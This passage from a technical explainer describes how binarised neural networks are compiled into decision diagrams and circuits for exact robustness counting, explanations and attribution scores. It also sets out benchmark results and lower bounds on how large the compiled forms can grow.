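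The output block also reduces to cardinality constraints. To decide whether class 3 scores higher than class 7, for example, the tool compares their weighted sums. Hidden neurons with the same weight for both classes cancel out, so the result depends only on how many of the remaining neurons favour class 3. With ten classes, each class is compared with the nine others, which makes 90 constraints.

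For each internal block, the tool then builds an OBDD over the block's inputs and outputs. The OBDD is true when the output bits are those the block would produce from the input bits. To build it, the tool states for each neuron that its output bit equals its constraint, and joins these statements with "and".

Two neighbouring blocks share the variables between them, since the outputs of one are the inputs of the next. If R(x, y) describes the first block and S(y, z) the second, the tool computes

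∃y (R(x, y) ∧ S(y, z)),

which is true if some setting of the hidden bits y fits both blocks. To eliminate a hidden bit, it takes the joined diagram once with the bit set to 0 and once with the bit set to 1, and combines the two with "or". This doesn't lose any information about the network's output, because each input x produces exactly one y. In the worst case, elimination takes time exponential in the number of variables, although Zhang and colleagues report that it worked well in their experiments.

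BNNQuanalyst adds the input region at the start, as another OBDD. It supports two kinds of region. The first contains all images that differ from a given image in at most r pixels. At least n − r of the n pixels must then keep their values, which is a cardinality constraint, so the diagram is small. For 784 pixels and r = 5, it has 779 × 6 = 4,674 decision nodes. The second kind lets a chosen set of pixels take any values and fixes the rest, so its diagram needs only one node per fixed pixel.

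The result is one OBDD per class, each containing the inputs from the region that the network assigns to that class. To check whether the label stays the same, the verifier counts the inputs in the original class and subtracts that number from the size of the region. In the example, 4 − 3 = 1 input gets a different label. A specification can also rule out one particular mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit, in which case the verifier counts only the inputs in the forbidden class. Neither specification needs its own diagram, because the verifier checks both by counting inputs in the relevant class diagrams.

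Unlike the SDDs that Shi and colleagues built, these diagrams cover only the chosen region. An input that belongs to none of them is outside the region, and the diagrams don't show how the network would classify it. A smaller region inside the first one is easy to handle, because the tool can combine it with the finished diagrams using "and". To expand the region from five flipped pixels to six, the tool compiles the network for the images with exactly six flipped pixels and combines the results with the old diagrams using "or".

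### What the shortcuts save

BNNQuanalyst uses input propagation to avoid describing what each block does for combinations of input bits that never occur. After compiling a block, it computes which outputs the block can produce from the region and compiles the next block only for those. In the example, the region produces only two combinations of y₁ and y₂, 10 and 00. Since y₂ is always 0, the output block's result depends only on y₁.

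Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of input propagation on two networks with 100 inputs. Without it, every run failed within eight hours or ran out of memory, even with two flipped pixels and 39 parallel workers. All the runs finished with input propagation, and the slowest took about ten minutes on a single worker. The gain depends on how much the region restricts the hidden neurons. One network had 16 inputs and 25 neurons in its first hidden layer, so even the full input space could produce at most 65,536 of the roughly 34 million combinations of hidden bits. Two other networks produced nearly all combinations when the tool compiled them for every possible input, so input propagation only added work.

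BNNQuanalyst also saves time by using a divide-and-conquer strategy to join the neurons of a block. It splits the neurons into two halves, compiles each half in the same way and joins the results. Adding the neurons one at a time would take the same number of joins, but every join would have to process a single growing diagram. With divide and conquer, most joins involve smaller diagrams. In six tests, this made compilation between 2.3 and 4 times faster. The time for the slowest test fell from 6,319 seconds to 1,599.

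The third measure is parallel computing. BDD4BNN used CUDD, a standard decision diagram package that runs on one processor core. BNNQuanalyst can also use Sylvan, which divides the operations among many workers, and can compile the two halves of a block at the same time. Compiling a network with 36 inputs over its whole input space took 10,947 seconds with CUDD, 2,412 with one Sylvan worker and 111 with 39. On small problems, coordinating the workers can take longer than the computation itself. Compiling all the blocks at once didn't help either, because a block can't use input propagation until the block before it is finished.

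### How large were the networks?

Zhang and colleagues tested BNNQuanalyst on 16 binarised networks with ten classes each. Twelve classify handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, and four classify clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The researchers shrank the images to fit the smaller networks and converted them to black and white. Each run could use up to eight hours and 256 gigabytes of memory.

Only four networks could be compiled for every possible input.

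| Inputs | Hidden neurons per layer | Test accuracy | Time with 39 workers | Nodes in all ten diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25, 20 | 14.9% | 0.26 s | 16,834 |
| 16 | 64, 32, 20 | 25.1% | 0.96 s | 19,535 |
| 25 | 25, 25, 20 | 33.7% | 13 s | 5,071,376 |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.1% | 111 s | 153,448,311 |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | over 8 hours | – |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 10%, so these are poor classifiers. Zhang and colleagues included them to test the compiler. The last network failed even though it has only ten hidden neurons. Shi and colleagues compiled networks with 256 inputs for the whole input space, but those networks had small filters and a single output bit. Here, every neuron takes input from the entire previous layer.

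For the 12 larger networks, Zhang and colleagues compiled only regions around ten test images per network. The table gives average times in seconds with 39 workers, excluding failed runs.

| Data set | Inputs | Hidden neurons per layer | Accuracy | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 | Failed at r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64 | 10 | 49.2% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 of 10 |
| MNIST | 100 | 50 | 73.3% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 84 | 0 of 10 |
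| MNIST | 100 | 100 | 75.2% | 1.2 | 3.3 | 64 | 734 | 0 of 10 |
| MNIST | 100 | 50, 20 | 71.1% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 50 | 0 of 10 |
| MNIST | 100 | 100, 50 | 77.4% | 2.8 | 5.9 | 45 | 1,086 | 2 of 10 |
| MNIST | 400 | 100 | 83.4% | 19 | 30 | 401 | 8,938 | 8 of 10 |
| MNIST | 784 | 100 | 85.1% | 70 | 102 | 1,962 | 5,702 | 8 of 10 |
| MNIST | 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 87.0% | 36 | 45 | 38 | 272 | 0 of 10 |
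| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 100 | 50.0% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 37 | 734 | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 50, 20 | 39.4% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 97 | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 100, 50 | 50.4% | 1.2 | 4.7 | 60 | 1,621 | 1 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 100 | 50.3% | 43 | 57 | 782 | 14,561 | 6 of 10 |

All runs with up to three flipped pixels succeeded. One of 120 runs failed with four flipped pixels, and 25 of 120 failed with five. Of those 25, 21 ran out of memory, which adding workers can't fix. CUDD, on a single core, failed in 51 of the 120 runs with five flipped pixels.

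The largest network, with 784 inputs, four internal blocks and 200 hidden neurons, was easier to compile than the network with the same inputs and a single layer of 100. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer probably matters most. But the larger network was also much more robust, which makes its diagrams simpler. In the runs at r = 4 for which they report diagram sizes, its diagram for the original class averaged 3,901 nodes. A diagram of the region alone is the same size, with 780 × 5 = 3,900 decision nodes and a terminal. The sizes match because none of the images in those regions changed class, so the diagram for the original class only had to represent the region.

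Where labels did change, the diagrams were far less compact. For the MNIST network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, the diagram for the original class averaged 870,294 nodes at r = 4, or roughly one node for every five of the region's 4.1 million or so images. A modern computer can run such a small network on all of these images in seconds, so compiling it is hardly worthwhile just to get the count. The result for the largest network at r = 5 is more impressive, because that region contains about 2.5 trillion images.

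Regions with a fixed set of free pixels gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues let 10, 15, 20 or 25 randomly chosen pixels vary, so each region contained between 1,024 and about 34 million images. With 39 workers, every run finished, and no network took more than 485 seconds on average, even with 25 free pixels. In these tests, adding layers consistently slowed compilation.

Zhang and colleagues also used the diagrams to find the largest number of pixels that can be flipped without ever changing the label. For the MNIST network with 100 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons, this number was zero for seven of ten images, so flipping one well-chosen pixel was enough to change the label. For the largest network, it was between one and six. Allowing up to 3% of the images in the region to change label raised the number in several cases. Of 80 such searches on four networks, 73 finished. From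 the largest network's diagrams, they also extracted prime implicants, which are sets of pixel values that guarantee a label, for regions in which only the top row of 28 pixels could vary.

### Comparison with learning and approximate counting

To compare BNNQuanalyst with diagram learning, Zhang and colleagues used a network from Shih and colleagues. It has 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons, and it distinguishes zeros from eights with 94% accuracy. The hardest of the three test images was a smiley face, which the network classifies as a zero.

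| Flipped pixels | Learned diagram | Learning time | BNNQuanalyst's diagram | Time with CUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 nodes | 29 s | 499 nodes | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 1,437 nodes | 430 s | 1,621 nodes | 0.02 s |
| 4 | 6,048 nodes | 3,481 s | 5,875 nodes | 0.04 s |
| 5 | 12,297 nodes | 25,645 s | 13,127 nodes | 0.09 s |
| 6 | – | over 8 hours | 31,067 nodes | 0.25 s |
| 7 | – | over 8 hours | 55,898 nodes | 0.52 s |

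The diagrams are of similar size, so the difference in time comes from how the two methods build them. Learning was fast only when the answer was trivial because no image in the region changed class. For the images of a zero and an eight, it took less than two seconds in such cases, but between about half an hour and an hour at seven flipped pixels.

The comparison with approximate counting was closer. NPAQ, the tool of Baluta and colleagues, translates the network into a logical formula and estimates the number of violations. Zhang and colleagues ran both tools on 360 problems, using four networks, 30 images and up to four flipped pixels. BNNQuanalyst, the exact method, solved all of them, while NPAQ ran out of time on 66, nearly all involving the largest network. BNNQuanalyst's lead shrank quickly as the region grew. For the network with 100 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons, BNNQuanalyst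 on a single core was about 400 times faster at r = 2 (0.8 seconds against 317), but only about six times faster at r = 4 (707 seconds against 4,090). NPAQ's settings allowed a 20% chance that an estimate would be off by more than a factor of 1.8, but every estimate was within 20% of the exact count.

BNNQuanalyst spent nearly all of its time building the diagrams. Counting then took less than five seconds on average in every group of problems, even on a single core. Building the diagrams from the blocks was essential, since all 12 attempts ran out of time when Zhang and colleagues instead gave NPAQ's formulas to a diagram compiler. Even the smallest formulas had over 300,000 variables, mostly added by the translation, and the compiler could no longer use the boundaries between blocks.

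In 2021, BDD4BNN could already handle networks with up to 784 inputs, four internal blocks and 200 hidden neurons. The extension made compilation faster but did not raise that maximum. Zhang and colleagues describe their work as the first exact quantitative analysis of binarised networks this large. That was the state of the art when they wrote, but researchers may have compiled larger networks exactly since 2023.

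## What can be computed once the compiled form exists?

Once BNNQuanalyst had built its diagrams, counting the violations took only seconds. Several other questions are just as quick to answer, because a program can make one pass through the diagram, computing each node's value from those of its two successors. Some questions require combining the diagram with altered copies of itself, which can again take a lot of computation.

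### Counting violations

The example neuron, which outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52, has a diagram with one node for A, two for B and one for C. To count the inputs that yield 1, a program computes for each node the fraction of inputs passing through it that end at 1. The terminals get 0 and 1, and every other node gets the average of its two successors. The node for C gets 1/2. The node for B gets 1/4 if A is 0 and 3/4 if A is 1, so the node for A gets 1/2, and four of the eight inputs yield 1. The same values can be used to check the specification "if A is 1, the output is 1". The B node reached when A is 1 has the value 3/4, so one of the four inputs with A=1 violates the specification.

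The same pass works if the inputs are not equally likely, as long as the input variables are independent, with the program taking a weighted average at each node. If C is 1 in only 10% of cases, for example, the violation rate among inputs with A=1 falls from 25% to 5%. Independence is a poor assumption for images, though, since neighbouring pixels tend to have the same colour.

### The robustness of one input

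On an OBDD, finding an input's robustness, the fewest bit flips that change its classification, is a shortest-path problem. Starting from the top, one can keep the input's value at each node for free or flip it at a cost of 1, and the aim is to reach the opposite terminal as cheaply as possible. So for each node,

r(node) = min(r(successor if kept), 1 + r(successor if flipped)).

For an input with output 1, r is 0 at the 0-terminal and infinite at the 1-terminal. For an input with output 0, these two values swap. The table shows the calculation for A=1, B=1, C=0, starting at the bottom of the diagram.

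| Node | Cost if kept | Cost if flipped | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | ∞ | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| B, after A=0 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| B, after A=1 | ∞ | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |

The input 110 therefore has robustness 2. No single flip changes the output, but flipping any two bits does.

Shi and colleagues credit this method to *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). It takes time linear in the size of the diagram and gives the answer for every radius at once, since an input with robustness k keeps its label under fewer than k flips and some set of k flips changes it. The diagram must cover enough of the input space to include the nearest input with the other label.

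Without a compiled form, checking a single radius is coNP-complete, but a SAT solver can still handle individual cases. Shi and colleagues describe how to write the network and the condition "at most k flips" as one logical formula, which is satisfiable exactly when at most k flips can change the label. The solver must repeat the search for each new image and each value of k tested.

### Average robustness over all inputs

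Running the recursion on all eight inputs of the example neuron gives a robustness of 2 for 110 and 001 and 1 for the other six, so the average is 10/8 = 1.25. With 256 binary variables there are 2^256 possible inputs, too many to run one at a time, so Shi and colleagues compute with whole sets of inputs.

Their algorithm starts with h₁, the set of inputs with output 1. The next set, h₂, contains the inputs that stay in h₁ after any single flip, h₃ contains those that stay in h₂ after any single flip, and so on. Each hₖ is therefore the set of inputs with output 1 and robustness at least k. To compute it, the algorithm takes the diagram for the previous set, fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, does the same for every other variable, and joins all the results with "and". For the neuron,

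- A gives B ∧ ¬C,
- B gives A ∧ ¬C,
- C gives A ∧ B.

Together these give A ∧ B ∧ ¬C, so h₂ contains only 110, and h₃ is empty. An input with robustness k is in the first k sets, so adding the set sizes counts it k times. The total is 4 + 1 = 5 for the inputs with output 1. Repeating the calculation on the negated function gives another 5 for the rest, which again makes 10/8. The last non-empty set contains the most robust inputs, so the algorithm also finds the maximum robustness.

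Shi and colleagues prove that computing average robustness is PP-hard without a compiled form, even if the average covers only the inputs with output 1. They take any formula g and add a new variable z. Every input that satisfies g ∧ z has robustness 1, because setting z to 0 makes the formula false. Adding up the robustness of these inputs counts the solutions of g, so a fast way to compute such averages would also give a fast way to count solutions.

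Compilation helps less with computing the average than it does with a single input. With 256 variables, each new set requires joining 512 diagrams, and these joins may take exponential time even when they start from a small SDD. Computing the average is therefore feasible for some compiled networks, but a small compiled form doesn't guarantee it.

### Inputs that push one way, or not at all

Some specifications concern the direction of an input's influence. A lender might require that a higher income never turn an approval into a rejection. An input is positively unate if changing it from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0, and negatively unate if the same change can never change the output from 0 to 1. For a single neuron, the signs of the weights determine this, so A and B in the example are positively unate and C is negatively unate. In a network, one pixel can feed several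 neurons that affect the output in opposite directions, so the signs of the weights are no longer enough to determine whether the pixel is unate.

A verifier can test whether a compiled network f is positively unate in an input x by looking for a setting of the other inputs where f is 1 when x is 0, and 0 when x is 1. If there is none, f is positively unate in x. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) notes that checking whether an OBDD is monotone, meaning positively unate in every input, takes time quadratic in its size.

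An input is unused if it never affects the output, which can happen even when its weight is non-zero. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 when 3A + 3B + C is at least 3 ignores C, because C alone can't reach the threshold and A or B alone can. Deciding whether a neuron uses an input is NP-hard in general, according to Shi and colleagues, but takes linear time on an SDD. In a fully reduced OBDD, an input is unused exactly when no node tests it. Checking for such nodes would verify, for example, that a salary recommendation never depends on the gender entry.

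### The smallest set of inputs that fixes a decision

Shih and colleagues also use compiled classifiers to explain individual decisions. A prime-implicant explanation is a minimal set of the input's values that guarantees the decision. The neuron's one violation, A=1, B=0, C=1, has the explanation "B=0 and C=1", because those two values make the output 0 whether A is 0 or 1.

To find such explanations, the algorithm takes the first variable in the diagram, A, and finds which settings of the other variables guarantee the output without it. If A is 0, the neuron outputs 1 when B ∧ ¬C is true, and if A is 1, it does so when B ∨ ¬C is true. Both conditions hold exactly when B ∧ ¬C does, so B=1, C=0 is enough without A. The remaining explanations must include A, and they are A=1, B=1 and A=1, C=0.

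A function can have exponentially many prime implicants, and Shih and colleagues can't guarantee that their algorithm runs in linear time. But when it explains a single decision, it can skip all branches that contradict the input. On four classifiers with 15 to 22 features, this made the search 1.4 to 2.6 times faster and the diagrams of explanations 4 to 15 times smaller.

A second type, the minimum-cardinality explanation, can be computed in linear time on an OBDD. For an input with output 1, it is found by switching as many 1s as possible to 0 without changing the decision. The two types can disagree. For the input 111, which the neuron maps to 1, the only prime-implicant explanation is "A=1 and B=1", while the minimum-cardinality explanations are 100 and 010. These suggest that A or B alone was responsible, even though A=1 doesn't guarantee the output, since 101 yields 0. Shih and colleagues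 prove that the minimum-cardinality explanations match the shortest prime-implicant explanations if the classifier is monotone. This neuron isn't monotone because C has a negative weight.

The difference was large in their study of a naive Bayes classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. Its OBDD has 630 nodes. One Republican had voted yes seven times, and the classifier would still have called him a Republican if he had changed four of those votes to no. But at least nine of his votes had to be held fixed to guarantee that label whatever the other votes were. Only the guarantee is useful for verification, because it proves that the label stays the same for every combination of the remaining inputs.

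### What the queries revealed about digit classifiers

Shi and colleagues applied these queries to small convolutional networks that they had trained on 16-by-16 black-and-white images of handwritten digits from the USPS data set.

For the network that distinguishes zeros from ones, Shi and colleagues found that the shortest prime-implicant explanation of a correctly classified zero consists of three white pixels. The network classifies every image with those three pixels white as a zero, which covers one in eight of all possible images. Shi and colleagues then filled in the other 253 pixels so that the picture looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. They could also make an image that looked like a zero but was classified as a one. The explanations could therefore be used to construct misclassified images, even though the network was right on 98.74% of the test images.

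They also marked each pixel as positively unate, negatively unate, unused or none of these. Most pixels were unate, so the network's behaviour was still fairly simple. Many pixels along the right and bottom edges were unused because the filters move in steps of two and never reach them. Another unused block was closer to the middle. Only one position of the second filter depended on those pixels, and the output neuron ignored its result, which testing on sample images could not have proved.

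The most striking comparison is between the two networks for ones and twos, which differ only in their random starting values.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| SDD size (branches at all nodes) | 3,653 | 440 |
| Average robustness, all 2^256 images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Maximum robustness | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

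The two networks have similar accuracy, but Network 1 is on average more than three times as robust as Network 2 over all possible images, and only 1.7 times as robust on the test images. The gap is larger over all possible images because that average gives every image equal weight, nearly all of them look like random noise, and Network 1 is much more stable on noise than on digits.

The test-image average is more informative for someone who wants to classify digits. It also takes less computation, since it needs only one linear pass per image, while the average over all images needs the algorithm that may take exponential time. Network 1 does better on both averages, but a single pair of networks is weak evidence that the two averages will usually rank networks the same way. Averages also obscure the worst cases. Flipping a single pixel changes Network 2's label for at least one test image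 of a one and at least one of a two.

### Attribution scores

Instead of naming a set of inputs, an attribution score gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The best-known is the SHAP score, based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's winnings among its members. Let v(s) be the expected output if the inputs in the set s keep their values and the others are random. With n inputs, the score of input F is

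Σ |s|! (n − |s| − 1)! / n! × [v(s ∪ {F}) − v(s)],

where the sum runs over all sets s that don't contain F. The score is the average change in the expected output when F's value becomes known, over all orders in which the values could become known.

For the violating input 101, with all eight inputs equally likely, A has a score of +1/6, while B and C have −1/3 each. The scores add up to −1/2, the difference between the actual output of 0 and the average output of 1/2. A=1 pushed the output towards 1, but B=0 and C=1 together pushed it further towards 0. The scores agree with the prime-implicant explanation, but they don't guarantee anything about other inputs.

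Computing each v(s) is a counting problem, and the number of sets doubles with every input. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) proves that SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time on deterministic and decomposable circuits if all inputs are equally likely. The weight of a set depends only on its size, so the algorithm needs only the sum of v(s) over all sets of each size. At an or-gate whose branches are mutually exclusive and mention the same variables, the branches' sums add. The parts of an and-gate share no variables, so their expected values multiply, and the sum for size 5, for example, combines the parts' sums for sizes 0 and 5, 1 and 4, and so on.

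Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, computed Shap scores for a binarised network that predicts whether house prices in a Californian district are above average. The network has 13 binary inputs and one hidden layer of 13 neurons. They converted it into a logical formula, then an SDD, and finally a circuit with 18,671 nodes. Computing all the scores for 100 inputs took 7.7 hours using only the network's outputs and 4.2 minutes using the polynomial-time algorithm on the circuit, which is about 110 times faster. Compiling took another 1.3 hours, nearly all of it spent on the formula, but the circuit was still between five and six times faster with that time included. Both methods gave identical scores, as expected, because the circuit represents the same function as the network.

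The speed-up is real but is only weak evidence about larger networks. Thirteen bits have only 8,192 combinations, so the circuit has more than twice as many nodes as the truth table has rows. The 7.7 hours also come from evaluating the formula for the scores directly. Reusing partial sums with a truth table would give v(s) for all 8,192 sets in about 100,000 additions per input, which should take well under a second. The polynomial-time algorithm would be more useful for a network that has too many inputs for a truth table but still has a small circuit.

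The choice of probabilities is a separate problem. Five of the 13 bits record a district's location relative to the sea, with one bit for each of five categories, so exactly one of them must be 1. A uniform distribution over all combinations therefore gives 27/32 of the probability to districts that can't exist. Bertossi and León acknowledge that the uniform distribution ignores dependencies between features. They suggest adding such dependencies as logical constraints, but leave that to future research.

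### Circuits for explanations only

An OBDD may provide more structure than is needed for explanations alone. Darwiche bases explanations on the complete reason for a decision, which is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and can be built from the input's own values with "and" and "or". For the input 110, this is (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬C) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C). Its prime implicants are the three explanations found above. The condition also shows how the decision can be altered. A change must make all three alternatives false, and the smallest changes that do so flip any two of the three values, which is why 110 has a robustness of 2.

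Computing a complete reason takes linear time if the inputs of every or-gate share no variables. This property is called or-decomposability, and the same property for and-gates makes satisfiability easy. A condition guarantees a decision only if it holds for every setting of the free inputs. An or-gate whose inputs share variables can always be true even when neither input is, as in A ∨ ¬A. If the inputs share no variables, the gate is always true only when one of its inputs is, so a program can handle each input separately.

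Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, compile to this form instead of OBDDs. Their algorithm arranges the features in a tree rather than a line, and stops expanding a partial input as soon as its class is certain. It builds a decomposable circuit for the inputs outside a class and then negates it, which swaps the and-gates and or-gates and makes the result or-decomposable. Or-decomposability alone doesn't make counting easy, but the algorithm's branches are mutually exclusive, so its circuits should allow counting too. The explanations don't depend on counting.

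With a four-hour limit per problem, the new algorithm finished 492 of 554 problems, and the previous one, which produces OBDDs, finished 166. On one problem with 22 features, compilation time fell from 24,374 seconds to 30, although the circuit shrank only from 2,893 nodes to 2,453. Zhang and Darwiche changed the search order, the stopping rule and the target form together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the weaker form contributed. The classifiers were Bayesian networks with at most 30 features, and whether neural networks would benefit as much is an open question. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) reports much larger circuits for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The largest had 3,837,629 nodes in total and took 323.9 seconds to compile.

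## Why do the compiled forms grow too large?

A circuit with nearly four million nodes fits in a computer's memory, but many compilations never finish, for three possible reasons: compilation may take too long even though a small result exists, the smallest possible result may be exponentially large, or the compiler may run out of memory on intermediate results far larger than the final one.

A compiled form can be small and still take a long time to compute. If a network satisfies its specification, no input violates it, so the diagram of violating inputs is a single terminal marked 0. But producing this diagram proves that the specification holds, and no known algorithm can always do that quickly. If every circuit for a function is exponentially large, however, compilation must be slow, because writing the circuit down takes exponential time.

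### The order of the variables

An OBDD is sometimes large only because it tests the variables in a bad order. One example is the function that is 1 when the two bits in each of n pairs are equal, so that x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₂ and so on. If the diagram tests the two bits of each pair one after the other, it needs one node for x₁ and two for y₁, one for each value of x₁. If the bits differ, the output is 0, and if they match, the diagram moves on to the next pair and the values of the first no longer matter. Each pair takes three nodes, so with the two terminals the diagram has 3n + 2 nodes, or 62 for 20 pairs.

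If the diagram instead tests all the x's before any of the y's, no two settings of the x's can lead to the same node, because each setting matches different y's. The diagram therefore needs 2^n − 1 nodes for the x's and another 2^n nodes to test y₁. After that comparison x₁ is irrelevant, so half as many nodes test y₂, and the number keeps halving until two nodes test the last bit. With the two terminals, this makes 3·2^n − 1 nodes, or 3,145,727 for 20 pairs. Each further pair roughly doubles the size of the diagram, whereas in the good order it adds only three nodes.

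The order can matter just as much for a single neuron. A neuron can treat the x's and the y's as the digits of two binary numbers and output 1 when the first number is at least as large as the second. Its weights are powers of two, positive for the x's and negative for the y's. A diagram that compares the digits pair by pair, starting with the most significant, needs at most three nodes per pair. A diagram that reads the whole first number before the second needs at least 2^n nodes, because any two of the 2^n possible first numbers give different outputs for some second number. No neuron with 2n inputs needs more than a constant times 2^n nodes, so with this order the neuron is within a constant factor of the worst case.

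Compilers that describe a layer by its inputs and outputs, as BNNQuanalyst does, have to choose an order for both sets of variables. If a layer copied its inputs, its diagram would test whether each output equals the corresponding input, and putting all the inputs before all the outputs would make that diagram exponentially large.

### Single neurons with no small circuit

Some neurons have large OBDDs under every variable order. A neuron with integer weights and 0/1 inputs computes a linear inequality, and earlier researchers had found such inequalities on n variables whose OBDDs all have a size exponential in √n. *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (de Colnet, 2021) proves a similar bound for DNNFs, which can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs. It shows that there are inequalities on n² variables whose DNNFs all have a size exponential in n. The same bound applies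 to d-DNNFs, SDDs and OBDDs, because they are all special cases of DNNFs.

The inputs of these neurons form an n-by-n grid. In binary, each weight contains exactly two 1s, one marking the input's row and one marking its column. The threshold is 2^(2n) − 1, which is 2n ones in binary. For n = 2, the threshold is 15 (1111 in binary) and the weights are as follows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
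| Row 1 | 5 (0101) | 9 (1001) |
| Row 2 | 6 (0110) | 10 (1010) |

Two selections of inputs, 5 + 10 and 9 + 6, add up to exactly 15. Each has one active input in every row and every column. Such a selection is a permutation, since it assigns a different column to each row. An n-by-n grid has n! of them, and each adds up to exactly the threshold.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem that any DNNF with s gates can be divided into at most s "rectangles". In a rectangle, the variables fall into two groups, each containing at least a third of them. The rectangle consists of every combination of certain settings of one group with certain settings of the other. The settings can be combined freely because of decomposability, which means that the two sides of an and-gate share no variables.

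In the example, let the two groups be the two rows. A rectangle that contained both 5 + 10 and 9 + 6 would also contain the recombinations 5 + 6 and 9 + 10. But the neuron outputs 0 for 5 + 6 = 11, so no rectangle can contain both permutations. In larger grids, the two recombinations of a pair of permutations add up to twice the threshold, so one of them is below the threshold unless both equal it.

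A recombination that hits the threshold must then also be a permutation, because of how the binary digits add up. It has zero, one or two active inputs in row 1, and the last digit of the threshold is 1, so the number of active inputs in that row must be odd, and therefore one. Nothing carries over to the next digit, so the same argument applies to row 2, and then to every other row and column. Each rectangle can therefore be cut down to one that contains only permutations, and de Colnet shows that such a rectangle covers only a tiny share of the n! permutations. Covering them all takes exponentially many rectangles, and so exponentially many gates.

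This means no compiler can keep every neuron's compiled form small by choosing a better order or a better kind of DNNF. It is much weaker evidence about the neurons that training produces. For 784 inputs, the proven lower bound is only about 100,000 gates, which a computer can easily store. For 10,000 inputs, it is more than 10^19. The proof also relies on extremely precise weights. With 784 inputs, some weights need 56 significant binary digits, whereas the single-precision numbers many networks use have 24. If the weights are integers with a fixed number of digits, the O(nW) bound keeps the diagram's size polynomial in the number of inputs.

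### Simple neurons, large networks

None of this applies to a neuron whose weights are all +1 or −1, because its diagram is small in every variable order. In binarised networks, the growth in size comes from combining the neurons.

De Colnet's proof also shows how this happens. Its last step concerns a function on an n-by-n grid of inputs that is 1 exactly when the active inputs form a permutation, which means that each row and each column contains at least one active input and at most one. A network can check these 4n conditions with 4n hidden neurons, whose weights are all of size 1, and an output neuron that fires when all the conditions hold. The diagrams of the hidden neurons have 4,592 decision nodes in total for a 28-by-28 grid, which needs 112 hidden neurons, and 59,600 for a 100-by-100 grid. Yet any DNNF for the 100-by-100 network has more than 10^19 gates.

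This example shows that small weights alone don't prevent large circuits. It doesn't prove that strictly binarised layers have large circuits, because those layers have no zero weights. Each hidden neuron in the example takes input from only one row or column, so its weight for every other input is zero.

A rough upper bound indicates how quickly the diagram for a dense binarised layer can grow. As it reads the inputs, the diagram has to track how many of them match the weights of each of the m neurons in the first layer. Partial inputs with the same m counts can share a node. After i inputs, there are at most (i + 1)^m combinations of counts, so a diagram over n inputs has at most n^(m+1) decision nodes, however many layers follow. With 64 inputs and two neurons, the bound is 262,144. With 64 inputs and ten neurons, it is 2^66, which is more nodes than a full decision tree would have. BNNQuanalyst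 failed to compile a network of this size for all inputs, though the bound does not prove that a small diagram was impossible.

### Diagrams that grow before they shrink

A compiler that adds one condition at a time can produce huge intermediate diagrams even when the final one is tiny. *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD* (de Colnet, Laarman and Lee, 2026) provides an extreme case. It studies random formulas with n variables that require every clause to be true, where each clause is an "or" of two literals, such as x₁ ∨ ¬x₄. The size of the smallest OBDD depends on the number of clauses per variable, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows.

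| Clauses per variable | Smallest OBDD |
|---|---|
| fewer than ½ | polynomial in n |
| between ½ and 1 | exponential in some power of n |
| more than 1 | one node |

In the last row, the output is always 0 because the clauses almost always contradict each other when there is more than one clause per variable.

Suppose a compiler adds the clauses in random order. With 10,000 variables and 11,000 clauses, the diagram should start small, become exponentially large after about 5,000 clauses, and stay that way until after about 10,000, when the clauses contradict each other and it collapses to a single node. Changing the variable order wouldn't help, because the result holds for the best order at each stage. The difficulty comes from building the diagram this way, since a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether clauses of two literals can all be true.

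Verification follows the same pattern when the specification holds, because the final diagram of violations is again one node. Neurons aren't random clauses, so the thresholds don't apply to them. But the example helps explain why BNNQuanalyst benefits so much from input propagation and from joining small diagrams first, since both keep intermediate diagrams small.

### How hard is the translation itself?

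Compiling a single neuron with long weights is NP-hard because a compiler could be used to solve subset sum, the NP-complete problem of whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. The numbers serve as the weights of two neurons, one with the target as its threshold and one with a threshold higher by 1. Once both neurons are compiled into diagrams, counting the inputs that reach each threshold is quick, and the difference between the counts is the number of selections that add up to the target. With the weights 5, 9, 6 and 10, nine of the 16 inputs reach 15 and seven reach 16, so two selections add up to exactly 15. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so this argument doesn't apply to short weights.

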